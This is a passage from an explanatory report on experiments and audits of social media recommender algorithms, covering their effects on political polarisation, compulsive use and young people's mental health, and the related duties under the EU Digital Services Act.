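When the platform runs the test, its engineers can change any part of the real system, on phones as well as computers, and its logs record what people saw. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, rate this design highly for realism and control but poorly for independence, because the company has to approve every change. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, says that platforms and researchers rarely collaborate in this way.

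Researchers can instead pay people to use one of the feeds a platform already offers, such as the chronological feed on X. This doesn't need the platform's permission, and it tests the algorithm people really use. But researchers can compare only the existing feeds, which differ in many ways, and they mostly have to trust participants to stay on the feed they were given.

The third design uses a browser extension, a program that participants install on their computers. It intercepts the posts a platform sends and passes them to the researchers' server, which reorders them before they reach the screen. This lets researchers test rankings that no platform offers. The extension doesn't work in phone apps, a redesign of the website can break it, and the people willing to install it may not be typical users.

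Like A/B tests of Facebook's 2018 formula, the three designs cannot show how politicians and publishers would respond if a whole platform changed its ranking. Condom-Tibau and colleagues recommend another option, using open platforms such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build working feeds. Researchers there can control the ranking without a company's permission, but only on services whose users differ from those on other platforms.

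### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Meta worked with academics on a set of experiments during the 2020 US election. In one experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users of Facebook and Instagram to a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on both platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though less uncivil content on Facebook. The switch had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

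A second experiment removed reshared posts. A third, described in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), showed people less content from sources that shared their politics. Neither changed political attitudes. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* concludes that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization".

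The experiments support only the conclusion that removing these features during one campaign did not detectably change attitudes. Participants had already been using the ranked feed, and switching it off would not necessarily undo any earlier influence, for example through accounts it had led them to follow.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. Before the experiment, in summer 2023, 76% of participants used X's ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. The assignment switched the algorithm on for about half of the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, and off for about half of the 3,759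 who had been using the ranked one.

| Measure | Effect of switching on (percentage points) | Effect of switching off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
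| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |

All the effects of switching on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off were. The switching-off experiment had three times as many people, so it should have detected an equal and opposite shift if there had been one. Neither switch changed party loyalty or affective polarisation.

The researchers' main explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. In the ranked feed, 27% of posts came from political activists and 11% from news outlets, compared with 22% and 27% in the chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 34% of political posts in the ranked feed and 31% in the chronological feed. Suppose Ben follows 50 accounts that each post once a day. The ranked feed shows him a few posts by a conservative activist who posts ten times a day, and he follows the activist. If he later returns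 to the chronological feed, 10 of its 60 daily posts will come from the activist. Most X users had been using the ranked feed before the experiment, so they had probably already followed such accounts, and they still followed them after the algorithm was switched off.

The data fit this explanation. After the experiment, 11.7% of those who had switched the algorithm on followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. In a smaller subsample, switching the algorithm on also increased the number of posts by conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds by 60%. This is good evidence that the algorithm changed both whom people followed and what they thought, but weaker evidence that the first change caused the second, because the experiment did not vary the two separately.

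People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to an algorithm. They were older and more educated on average. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but they may also care more about controlling what they see. Opinions seem to have changed mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure. X has since replaced its ranking system, so the direction and size of the effect may have changed.

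### Demoting hostile posts

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to test the effect of posts that express anti-democratic attitudes. A language model checked each political post for eight such attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four of them made up about a tenth of the average feed. The approach builds on *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), which turned social scientists' measures of anti-democratic attitudes into a goal for ranking. Ranking feeds this way had already reduced animosity in a laboratory test with a fixed feed.

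The field experiment ran for ten days in summer 2024, and 1,256 X users completed it. The extension left their feeds unchanged for three days, then altered some of the feeds for seven. In one group of 727, half the participants had hostile posts moved far down their feeds, which cut the number they saw by 91%. In another group of 529, half had extra hostile posts added to their feeds, which raised the number they saw by 23%.

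| Change to the feed | Warmth towards the other party (degrees) | Likely range (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.1 | +0.2 to +4.1 |
| More hostile posts | −2.5 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

The 91% cut in hostile posts and the 23% increase had effects of about the same size. If feelings changed in proportion to the number of hostile posts, the cut should have had about four times the effect of the increase, but the likely ranges are so wide that the similarity could be chance. It is more reassuring that the effects went in opposite directions, as predicted, and that most participants noticed no change in their experience of X.

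People shown fewer hostile posts also reported less anger while scrolling, by 5 points out of 100, but this difference had disappeared by the time of the survey after the experiment. That survey took place the day after the feeds changed back, so it can't show whether the warmer feelings lasted. Engagement did not change significantly, but with only a few hundred people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a loss of a few per cent, which a platform would care about.

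### Ranking by approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking promotes content that people on opposing sides are likely to value, whereas demotion reduces the reach of divisive content. Suppose 60% of left-wing readers and 4% of right-wing readers would approve of an attack on a Republican senator, while 30% and 26% would approve of a report on a housing bill that both parties wrote. If the two sides are equal in number, the attack has the higher average approval, at 32% to 28%. A simple bridging rule scores each post by its approval on the side that likes it less, so the housing report ranks higher, at 26% to 4%.

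X applies this principle in Community Notes, its system for adding users' corrections to posts, and Meta has used it as a signal for ranking comments. Such systems can use real reactions from people who usually disagree. Without that data, a ranker has to predict approval from the text, either by estimating each side's reaction or by looking for qualities such as curiosity and respect. The second method is a looser form of bridging, because a respectful post can still please only one side.

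### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested both methods in a much larger browser-extension experiment. It covered 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. The researchers assigned each person at random to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition that a panel of experts judged:

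1. Uprank Bridging reordered posts and comments by the average of six scores, for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity.
2. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic started with the same average. It then subtracted half of a score for divisive rhetoric, such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and half of a score for toxicity, such as insults and threats.
3. Diverse Approval replaced posts about political or social issues. The new posts were ones that a language model expected both the average Republican and the average Democrat to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
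4. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that contradict party stereotypes, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
5. Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, matched to topics the person had been reading about. A quarter came from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones, and they made up no more than 15% of the feed.

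The first two rankings can order the same posts differently. Suppose a story about helping a neighbour scores 0.60 for the six good qualities and zero for everything else, while a well-argued attack on a party scores 0.70 for the good qualities, 0.40 for divisive rhetoric and 0.20 for toxicity. The first ranking puts the attack on top, but the second lowers the attack's score to 0.40 (0.70 − 0.20 − 0.10), which puts the story on top. In practice, each of these rankings moved the average item by about 15 places in a list of 50.

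Across all five rankings, the index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD, with a likely range of about 0.003 to 0.051. The index combined the thermometer with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap shrank by 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40, but this could be chance, since the likely range runs from a fall of 3.0 degrees to a rise of 0.1.

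The study had ten main outcomes, and the fall in polarisation would not pass the strictest statistical correction for testing so many. The finding is more credible because reducing polarisation was the stated purpose of four of the five rankings, and all five estimates point the same way. But the five rankings were compared with the same control group, so a chance quirk in that group would affect every estimate, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

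The table shows each ranking separately. A dagger (†) marks results that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time.

| Ranking | Polarisation (SD) | Reported experiences (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
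| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Diverse Approval, the closest of the five to true bridging, had the smallest estimated effect on polarisation, and people given this ranking spent less time on X. The paper's conclusion credits "bridging content", but these results are weaker evidence for bridging than that implies. The principle may still be sound, since the researchers did not systematically check the language model's guesses about what each party's supporters would like, and the ranking may have promoted the wrong posts. The differences between the five effects on polarisation are also small enough that they could be due to chance.

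The paper's headline figures for time spent are an increase of 0.32 minutes a day on X and decreases of 0.37 on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit. Participants averaged only about three minutes a day on X on their computers, so the increase there is about a tenth. But the paper's tables give almost identical figures for the two Uprank rankings alone. A simple average of all five rankings is only 0.13 minutes on X, so 0.32 probably describes those two. Either way, some rankings that companies haven't adopted can increase use of a platform, so reducing polarisation doesn't always mean that users spend less time there.

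Reported experiences got worse by 0.038 SD overall. The survey asked whether people had recently felt a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful there, had an experience that affected them badly, or seen content that was bad for the world. Challenging Stereotypes and Add News account for most of the decline. News can be upsetting, and people may dislike having their expectations contradicted by accounts they never chose to follow. Add News had one of the largest effects on polarisation and the worst effect on experience. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic is the most promising of the five because it reduced polarisation without a clear loss in experience.

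The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Even the rankings that added news did not improve news knowledge, although the test consisted only of judging whether five headlines were true. General trust in people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

A full launch might have a larger effect than the study found, because the extension couldn't change what participants saw on their phones. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer. Someone who scrolled for half an hour on a laptop and an hour on a phone would have had the new ranking for only a third of the time.

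Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 completed the last survey, in January 2025. People dropped out at similar rates with and without the new rankings, so dropout probably didn't create the difference between the groups. But those who stayed may respond differently from those who left. Participants had had the new rankings for only three to four months by the final survey, so the attitude results don't cover six months of exposure.

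### Why the results differ

The experiments' results differ partly because they tested different changes. Switching between ranked and chronological feeds had no detectable effect on affective polarisation on Meta's platforms or X. The experiments that did find an effect selected posts for particular qualities of their text or for the reliability of their source. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and these changes may offset each other. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil content but increased political and untrustworthy content.

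The studies also measured different outcomes. Gauthier and colleagues found effects on views about current events, and suggest that party loyalty and feelings about the parties are harder to change in a short time. Piccardi and colleagues asked only about warmth towards the other party, whereas Stray and colleagues measured the difference in warmth towards the two parties. The changes of 2.1 and 1.5 degrees are therefore in slightly different quantities, although Stray and colleagues present them as similar results.

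The platform may matter too, since politics draws people to X more than to most other services. When Stray and colleagues excluded everyone who had used X just before the experiment, the fall in polarisation shrank from 0.027 to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer distinguishable from zero. This is only weak evidence, because a smaller sample also makes an effect harder to detect.

Some experiments that found no effect may have missed a very small one. Judging from the published figures, Gauthier and colleagues' estimate for switching the algorithm on is consistent with a change of up to about 0.04 SD in their combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation. The effect found in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge falls within that range. Meta could test whether the platform or the type of ranking change matters more by demoting hostile posts on Facebook in an experiment with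 enough people to detect an effect of 0.03 SD.

### What a small shift could mean for a population

No individual would notice a shift of 0.027 SD, which would move a person in the exact middle of the population down by about one percentile, but it could affect many people across a large platform. If polarisation scores follow a bell curve and everyone's score falls by that amount, the share of people above the original cutoff for the most polarised 5% would fall to 4.7%. Among 100 million users, about 270,000 fewer people would be above that cutoff.

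That calculation assumes that the most hostile people change as much as everyone else, which the experiment did not establish. Support for partisan violence, a more direct sign of danger, did not fall.

Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5-degree reduction as equal to two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation, which is about 0.6 degrees a year. This conveys the size of the effect but could mislead, because a one-off reduction doesn't stop the trend. If the gap kept growing at the same rate, it would return to its old level in two and a half years. They also cite a review in which other methods reduced polarisation by an average of 5.4 degrees. Most of those were single sessions with doubtful lasting effects, whereas a platform can apply a new ranking to everyone indefinitely.

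The largest unknown is how people who post would respond. Political parties told Facebook that they had adapted to its 2018 formula, and they would presumably adapt to a bridging formula too. Stray and colleagues expect this to increase the benefit, because politicians and journalists would write more constructively. But some would probably learn to make the same attacks through personal stories and polite language, which could offset part of the gain.

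### Who chooses the political outcome?

A company that ranks posts to make people feel warmer towards their opponents is deliberately changing political attitudes. Stray and colleagues accept that this raises serious ethical and political questions. They respond that they want to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it, and that they judged success by existing measures.

The details still involve political choices. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" penalises moral outrage, so an angry but accurate account of police violence could rank below a courteous defence of it. The eight attitudes that Piccardi and colleagues targeted include opposition to bipartisanship, which a voter can hold for good reasons. A rule that requires approval from both main parties favours what they already agree on and disadvantages causes that neither yet supports. More fundamentally, dislike of a party can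 be a reasonable response to what it has done.

One reply is that no feed is politically neutral. X's algorithm made opinions more conservative, whether or not anyone intended it to, and a chronological feed favours whoever posts most. This is a good reason to test every ranking for political effects, including the one already in use, but it doesn't give a company's engineers the authority to decide which effects are desirable.

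A company could make its choices easier to challenge by publishing the rule, letting people turn it off and measuring policy opinions as well as feelings about the parties. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge did not include policy opinions among its main outcomes, so it can't show whether its rankings moved people towards one party's positions. A ranking that did so would be much harder to defend, even if it made people less hostile.

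A less contentious reason to demote hostile political posts is that users may not want them. In the earlier audit of Twitter, users said they preferred the political posts in their chronological feeds to those the algorithm chose. A company that acts on those answers is following its users' wishes instead of its own view of how people should feel about politics. But the same reasoning would require it to keep showing hostile posts to people who say they want them.

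## Measuring compulsive use and harm to young people

Arguments about teenagers and social media often combine three claims: that feeds cause use people regret, that feeds increasingly concentrate on harmful content, and that social media damages mental health. Each can be true without the others. For example, one teenager may regret spending three hours a night watching harmless football clips, while another sees several videos about self-harm in ten minutes.

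The claims also need different evidence. To test for regretted use, researchers need people's own judgments and an experiment that changes the feed or lets people limit it. To test for narrowing, they need records of what a service showed to accounts that behaved differently. To test for effects on mental health, they have to measure symptoms in people whose use changed for some reason other than their mood, because unhappy teenagers may use their phones more.

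### Regret, habit and addiction

Amnesty International's *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) reports a poll of 1,000 people aged 13 to 25 in France, in which more than eight in ten said they spent too much or far too much time on social media. For *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), researchers analysed 34,000 phone screenshots and asked participants to rate their regret about sessions on a seven-point scale. People regretted viewing recommended content and comment threads most, posts from accounts they subscribed to somewhat less, and messaging and searching least. But if people open a recommended feed mainly when they are putting off work, they may regret putting off the work more than what they watched or read.

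*Digital Addiction* (2022), by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, reports the best experiment on self-control, which is the one Brown cites. The researchers paid some American adults to use social media less for three weeks and gave others an app that let them set daily limits. The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day. Use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, which suggests that social media use is partly habit. 78% of participants set binding limits, which people with perfect self-control would have had no reason to do. The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Beyond this directly measured effect, the researchers used a model to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, though this figure depends on the model's assumptions. For someone who spends two and a half hours a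 day on these apps, that would be about 46 minutes.

After an hour of use, TikTok shows under-18s a reminder that they can dismiss, which is different from a limit they choose for themselves. The reminder reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that NPR reported in 2024.

The best kind of interruption may also depend on the person. *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain pop-up with two kinds of gradually increasing friction, one visual and one based on vibration, in a week-long study of 104 people. The pop-up worked best for highly impulsive participants. Such tests should also measure use of other apps. *SwitchTube* (2026) compared three versions of a YouTube-like app but did not measure time on YouTube itself, so any fall in use could partly reflect a move back to YouTube.

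A habit is something a person does on cue with little thought, such as opening an app at a bus stop. Clinicians require much more to diagnose an addiction. The closest condition recognised in the World Health Organization's classification of diseases is gaming disorder, which involves losing control over gaming, putting it ahead of other activities and continuing despite harm, with serious impairment that normally lasts at least a year. Neither that classification nor the main American psychiatric manual includes social media addiction.

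Estimates of compulsive use depend heavily on whether researchers count people who feel addicted or people who have symptoms. In *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (2025), Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood found that 18% of American Instagram users felt at least somewhat addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. In *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019), Cheng, Burke and Davis, who worked at Facebook, surveyed 20,000 users and estimated that 3.1% of Facebook users in the United States had serious problems with sleep, work or relationships that they blamed on Facebook. On a service with 100 million users, that would be about three million people.

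### How a sock-puppet audit works

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run artificial accounts and record what a service recommends to them. Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* (2023) describes an audit of TikTok's For You feed:

1. Create accounts that differ in one respect. The researchers registered 40 accounts as 13-year-olds, half in the United States and half in Kenya, and split them into four groups. TikTok disabled nine of the Kenyan accounts, which left 31.
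2. Fix a rule for watching. An account watched a video twice if its description contained a term from a list, and skipped it otherwise. One list had 150 terms related to mental health and another had 480 general ones, such as "comedy". The accounts did not like, follow, comment or search.
3. Run the groups in parallel. Each account scrolled for just under an hour a day for ten days, so that news events and the time of day would affect every group alike.
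4. Label the videos. A program counted those with a mental health term in the description. Three reviewers also sorted a sample of 540 videos into nine kinds of potentially harmful content, or none, and the majority decided.
5. Compare the groups day by day.

| What the US accounts rewatched | Mental health videos in their feeds |
|---|---|
| Mental health terms only | 40–55% at the first peak, between days five and eight |
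| Mental health and general terms | Under 1% |
| General terms only | 2–4% for three of the five accounts |

The accounts with general interests serve as controls, which make it possible to tell whether TikTok was responding to an account's behaviour or showing everyone the same thing. These accounts rewatched videos about pets, travel and comedy as well as mental health, and saw hardly any mental health content, so the strong narrowing occurred only in accounts that showed no other interest. A teenager in a very low mood may behave like that, but most teenagers don't.

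The feed also did not necessarily become more extreme. Halfway through, one group switched to rewatching only videos with terms closely linked to depression and self-harm. In the United States, the share of mental health content in that group's feeds then fell, apparently because so few videos in the feeds contained those terms.

The reviewers classed 17% of the sampled videos from the first day as potentially harmful, and 44% of those from the tenth. Of the 147 potentially harmful videos in the sample, 68 showed people talking about their own anxiety, depression or self-harm without romanticising it, which might comfort some viewers. Twenty glamorised or trivialised such problems, described plans for self-harm or suicide, or encouraged them. Amnesty International argues that the danger comes from seeing many such videos. The 44% measures how much of the sampled feed dealt with distress by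 the tenth day, rather than how much broke TikTok's rules.

The automated accounts probably understated the effect on someone who seeks out sad videos. About half of the potentially harmful videos in the sample had no listed term in their descriptions, so the accounts would have skipped them. When a researcher scrolled by hand and could respond to images and music, 57% to 72% of the videos recommended after the first three to 20 minutes concerned mental health.

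### The French study and TikTok's objections

For the 2025 study, a researcher manually ran three accounts in France, again registered as 13-year-olds, and rewatched any video about sadness or mental health. All three accounts were shown sad videos within five minutes, before the researcher had signalled any preference. Within 20 minutes, the feeds were almost entirely mental health videos, and within 45 minutes, two of the three accounts were shown videos expressing suicidal thoughts.

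The team then tested whether the result would repeat. They copied between 150 and 393 videos from one account's history and made ten new accounts watch them for the same lengths of time. After a 30-minute wait, they collected 201 recommendations for each account without sending TikTok any further signals. When 4.9% of the copied videos were sad ones that the original account had rewatched, almost 13% of the new recommendations were sad. When 7.6% were, 16% of the new recommendations were sad. The team didn't count a video as sad if reviewers disagreed about it.

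The increase is less surprising than Amnesty International suggests. The original account skipped most other videos, so the sad ones made up a much larger share of its viewing time than of its list. The study still shows that watching sad videos can raise the amount of such content even if the account never likes a video.

TikTok said the "experiment" ignored how real people use the app and "was designed to reach a predetermined result" (Northeastern University, *TikTok still delivering self-harm and suicidal content in France, Northeastern research finds*). It also said 95% of the content had nothing to do with self-harm, and that it removes nine in ten rule-breaking videos before anyone sees them. More recently, it called the European Commission's preliminary finding about rabbit holes "fundamentally inaccurate" (Dittmer, 2026, *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social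 Media*).

The objection about behaviour is fair, because these accounts show what the system can do to a determined viewer but not how often this happens. The 95% figure is a weaker defence, because it leaves out the sad and depressive videos, which were the larger group. Even 5% would mean ten self-harm videos for a child who watches 200.

An academic audit found similar narrowing. Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, ran 30 new TikTok accounts for a week. Each began by searching for phrases that either expressed distress or asked for help with depression. Mental health videos then made up about 45% of the feed for accounts that lingered on them for an extra 25 seconds, 11% to 13% for accounts that skipped them, and 16% to 20% for accounts that watched every video briefly. Accounts that searched for help got more supportive videos but still got harmful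 ones. The language model that labelled the videos was only moderately accurate at recognising harm, so the overall shares of mental health videos are more reliable than the split between supportive and harmful ones.

The same thing happens with harmless subjects. Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* that 53% to 66% of the videos shown to accounts interested in gaming were about gaming. TikTok therefore doesn't need to favour sad videos to fill a feed with them, because an ordinary system for matching interests will fill it that way unless it treats some subjects differently.

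### What real users' data add

Researchers can learn how common such feeds are from people who donate their viewing histories. *AutoLike* (2025) describes an analysis of 347 TikTok users' histories, which found that 30% to 50% of videos were personalised and that likes and follows had the strongest influence. Amnesty's accounts did not like or follow anything, which is another reason to think they understated what a keen viewer could receive.

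*Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) compared a month of videos shown to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 people without, 1.03 million videos in all. According to *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, the feeds of people with eating disorders had 146% more videos about appearance, 335% more about dieting and 142% more about exercise. This is good evidence that vulnerable people get different feeds, but it can't show whether the feeds made them ill, because people already preoccupied with food would probably watch more dieting videos.

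An assessor regularly needs both donated histories, which can show who saw what, and artificial accounts, which can be used to test which behaviour changes a feed. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their findings soon went out of date.

### Does social media harm teenagers' mental health?

The largest randomised experiments involve adults. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks, which improved their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations (SD). Allcott also led a later study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), of about 35,000 people before the 2020 US election. People who left Facebook for six weeks felt 0.060 SD better than those who left for one week, and the difference for Instagram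 was 0.041 SD. The Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25, though the researchers treat that finding as exploratory.

Trials with children are rarer and smaller. In *Screen Media Use and Mental Health of Children and Adolescents* (2024), Schmidt-Persson and colleagues asked half of 89 Danish families to cut leisure screen time to three hours a week for two weeks. Their children's emotional and behavioural difficulties fell by 0.53 standard deviations. The effect is large, but it came from cutting nearly all leisure screen use, including television, and the parents who rated their children knew which group they were in.

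Studies that follow the same children for years disagree. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata and colleagues, 2025) followed almost 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten. When a child's use rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms were slightly higher a year later, but higher symptoms did not predict more use. Cheng, Panayiotou and Humphrey (2025) studied about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 in Greater Manchester and found that heavier use did not predict more anxiety or depression the following year. Neither study could rule out that other changes in a child's life, such as bullying, affected the results.

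Compulsive use may be a better warning sign than total screen time. In *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories* (2025), Xiao and colleagues followed 4,285 American children. Those whose social media use became increasingly compulsive were 2.14 times as likely to show suicidal behaviour as those with low compulsive use. Total screen time at the start did not predict suicidal behaviour. Distress could also cause compulsive use, so the result is better evidence of which children need help than of what causes the behaviour.

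The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in teenage depression since the early 2010s. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in *Nature* that the studies mostly show small or mixed associations, and that young people who already have problems use social media more. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of over 355,000 teenagers and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being. Haidt objects that this analysis combines social media with television and gaming, and girls with boys. He argues that the link between social media and poor mental health is stronger for girls.

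They also disagree about experiments. Christopher Ferguson's 2024 review of 27 of them found an average effect of 0.088 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that the review included studies lasting only a day or so, when people may miss their apps, and that experiments lasting at least two weeks mostly found benefits from cutting back. Haidt also argues that a girl who quits Instagram on her own may lose touch with her friends, but might benefit if they all quit together. This is harder to test with individuals, so researchers in Bradford, England, have designed a trial in which whole school year groups would limit their use at the same time.

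Part of the dispute is about what counts as a small effect. As with polarisation, a shift too small for any individual to notice can affect many people. If 10% of users have symptoms above a clinical cutoff, an improvement of 0.06 SD for everyone would cut that share to about 9%, or about a million fewer people on a service with 100 million users. Current evidence supports a small average harm to adults and gives stronger reasons for concern about young women and compulsive users. It doesn't establish that social media caused most of the rise in teenage depression.

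An average can also hide opposite effects. Beyens and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, questioned 63 Dutch teenagers six times a day for a week. After browsing passively, 46% tended to feel better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse.

### How much is due to the recommender?

None of these mental health studies switched off only the recommender. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), one of the more convincing studies of harm, covers a period before Facebook had a personalised feed. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, and the evidence suggests the main reason was that students compared themselves unfavourably with each other.

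People also stay on a service because others use it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found that American students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, themselves included, to leave. Changing the ranking would not remove the fear of missing what everyone else is watching.

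Autoplay also adds to use. When Schaffner and colleagues had a group of Netflix viewers turn it off, the viewers watched less each day and in shorter sessions. Notifications may matter more for some people than others. In the Facebook survey, people with problematic use were more likely than others to respond to notifications and sent more messages, but spent a smaller share of their time on the News Feed. That survey predates the spread of recommended short videos, so these patterns may have changed.

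The recommender's contribution is clearest in the narrowing of feeds, since the audits changed only what accounts did and the feeds changed in response. The recommender probably also accounts for a good deal of the time people spend, because those who were moved to chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram used the apps much less. How much it contributes to mental health problems is unknown.

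A company could measure it by varying two features at once. Suppose it assigned teenagers at random to four versions of an app and found these averages:

| Minutes a day | Personalised | Not personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Endless scrolling | 90 | 65 |
| A stop every 20 videos | 70 | 60 |

Personalisation adds 25 minutes of use when scrolling is endless but only 10 when the feed stops. Personalisation therefore doesn't account for a fixed share of use, and testing personalisation or endless scrolling alone would not show how the two reinforce each other.

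### What an assessor should request

- **Night use.** The company should report how many minutes under-18s spend on the app between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. on school nights, and on how many nights a week. It should also say how many of those sessions began with a notification. Any measure to reduce night use needs its own test, since the "sleep reminder" campaign that Luo studied increased it.
- **Failed attempts to stop.** Useful figures include how often people exceed limits they set themselves, and how many say afterwards that they regret the session.
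- **Repeated exposure per person.** An assessor should ask how many videos on sad, self-harm, dieting or similar themes each person sees in a day and a month, and how many come in a row. About 13% of the 16,000 Instagram posts that the British teenager Molly Russell viewed in the six months before her death concerned suicide, depression or self-harm, or about 11 a day. A count of rule-breaking posts can miss that accumulation entirely.
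- **Results for the most exposed users.** If 1,000 teenagers each watch 100 videos and 1% of all those videos concern self-harm, the average is one each. But 20 of them might have seen 50 each and the rest none. The company should therefore report the top 5% and top 1% of users as well as the average, with separate figures by age and sex.
- **Time to recover.** A student in Manila told Amnesty International that his feed stayed sad after his mood had improved. The company can measure how many days a feed takes to return to its earlier mix once someone starts skipping such videos.
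- **Tests with personalisation off.** These should assign people at random, last for months and measure sleep, regret and symptoms as well as time. Results for people who had the most concentrated feeds beforehand should appear separately, because a benefit to them could vanish in the average.

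## Meeting legal limits and checking compliance

An assessor may be unable to get a company's figures on night use or repeated exposure unless a law, court order or settlement requires the company to provide them. In the European Union, a single law sets many of these requirements. In the United States, they come mainly from lawsuits and individual states, so a company's duties depend on where its users live.

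### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to platforms that publish material from users or sellers. It therefore covers social media feeds and online marketplaces, but not a service such as Netflix, which supplies its own catalogue. Six duties matter most for recommender systems:

| Duty | Who has it | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (Article 27) | All but the smallest platforms | Explain in its terms, in plain language, the main parameters of its recommender system and why some count more than others |
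| A feed without profiling (Article 38) | Very large platforms | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling |
| Risk assessment (Article 34) | Very large platforms | Assess at least once a year how its design contributes to risks such as harm to minors, mental well-being and elections |
| Mitigation (Article 35) | Very large platforms | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
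| Audit (Article 37) | Very large platforms | Pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year |
| Data access (Article 40) | Very large platforms | Give approved researchers the data they need to study these risks |

A very large platform has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the duties that apply only to these platforms and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

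The disclosure duty doesn't require companies to publish numbers. A company can write that replies count for more than likes without saying how much more, yet in Ana's feed, raising the weight of a reply from 15 to 16 reversed the order of two posts.

Profiling means automatically using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. Neither a list of the most-watched videos in a country nor a plain chronological feed involves profiling. Both can still scroll endlessly and play the next video automatically, so Article 38 lets people avoid personalisation but not the other features that keep them watching.

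The audit checks whether the company has met its duties, not whether the feed is safe. A company that assesses a risk carefully and takes sensible measures can pass even if many users still come to harm. Researchers with access to the data could measure that harm, but access has been a problem. In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings on TikTok's handling of researchers' access to public data, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

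### The Commission's case against TikTok

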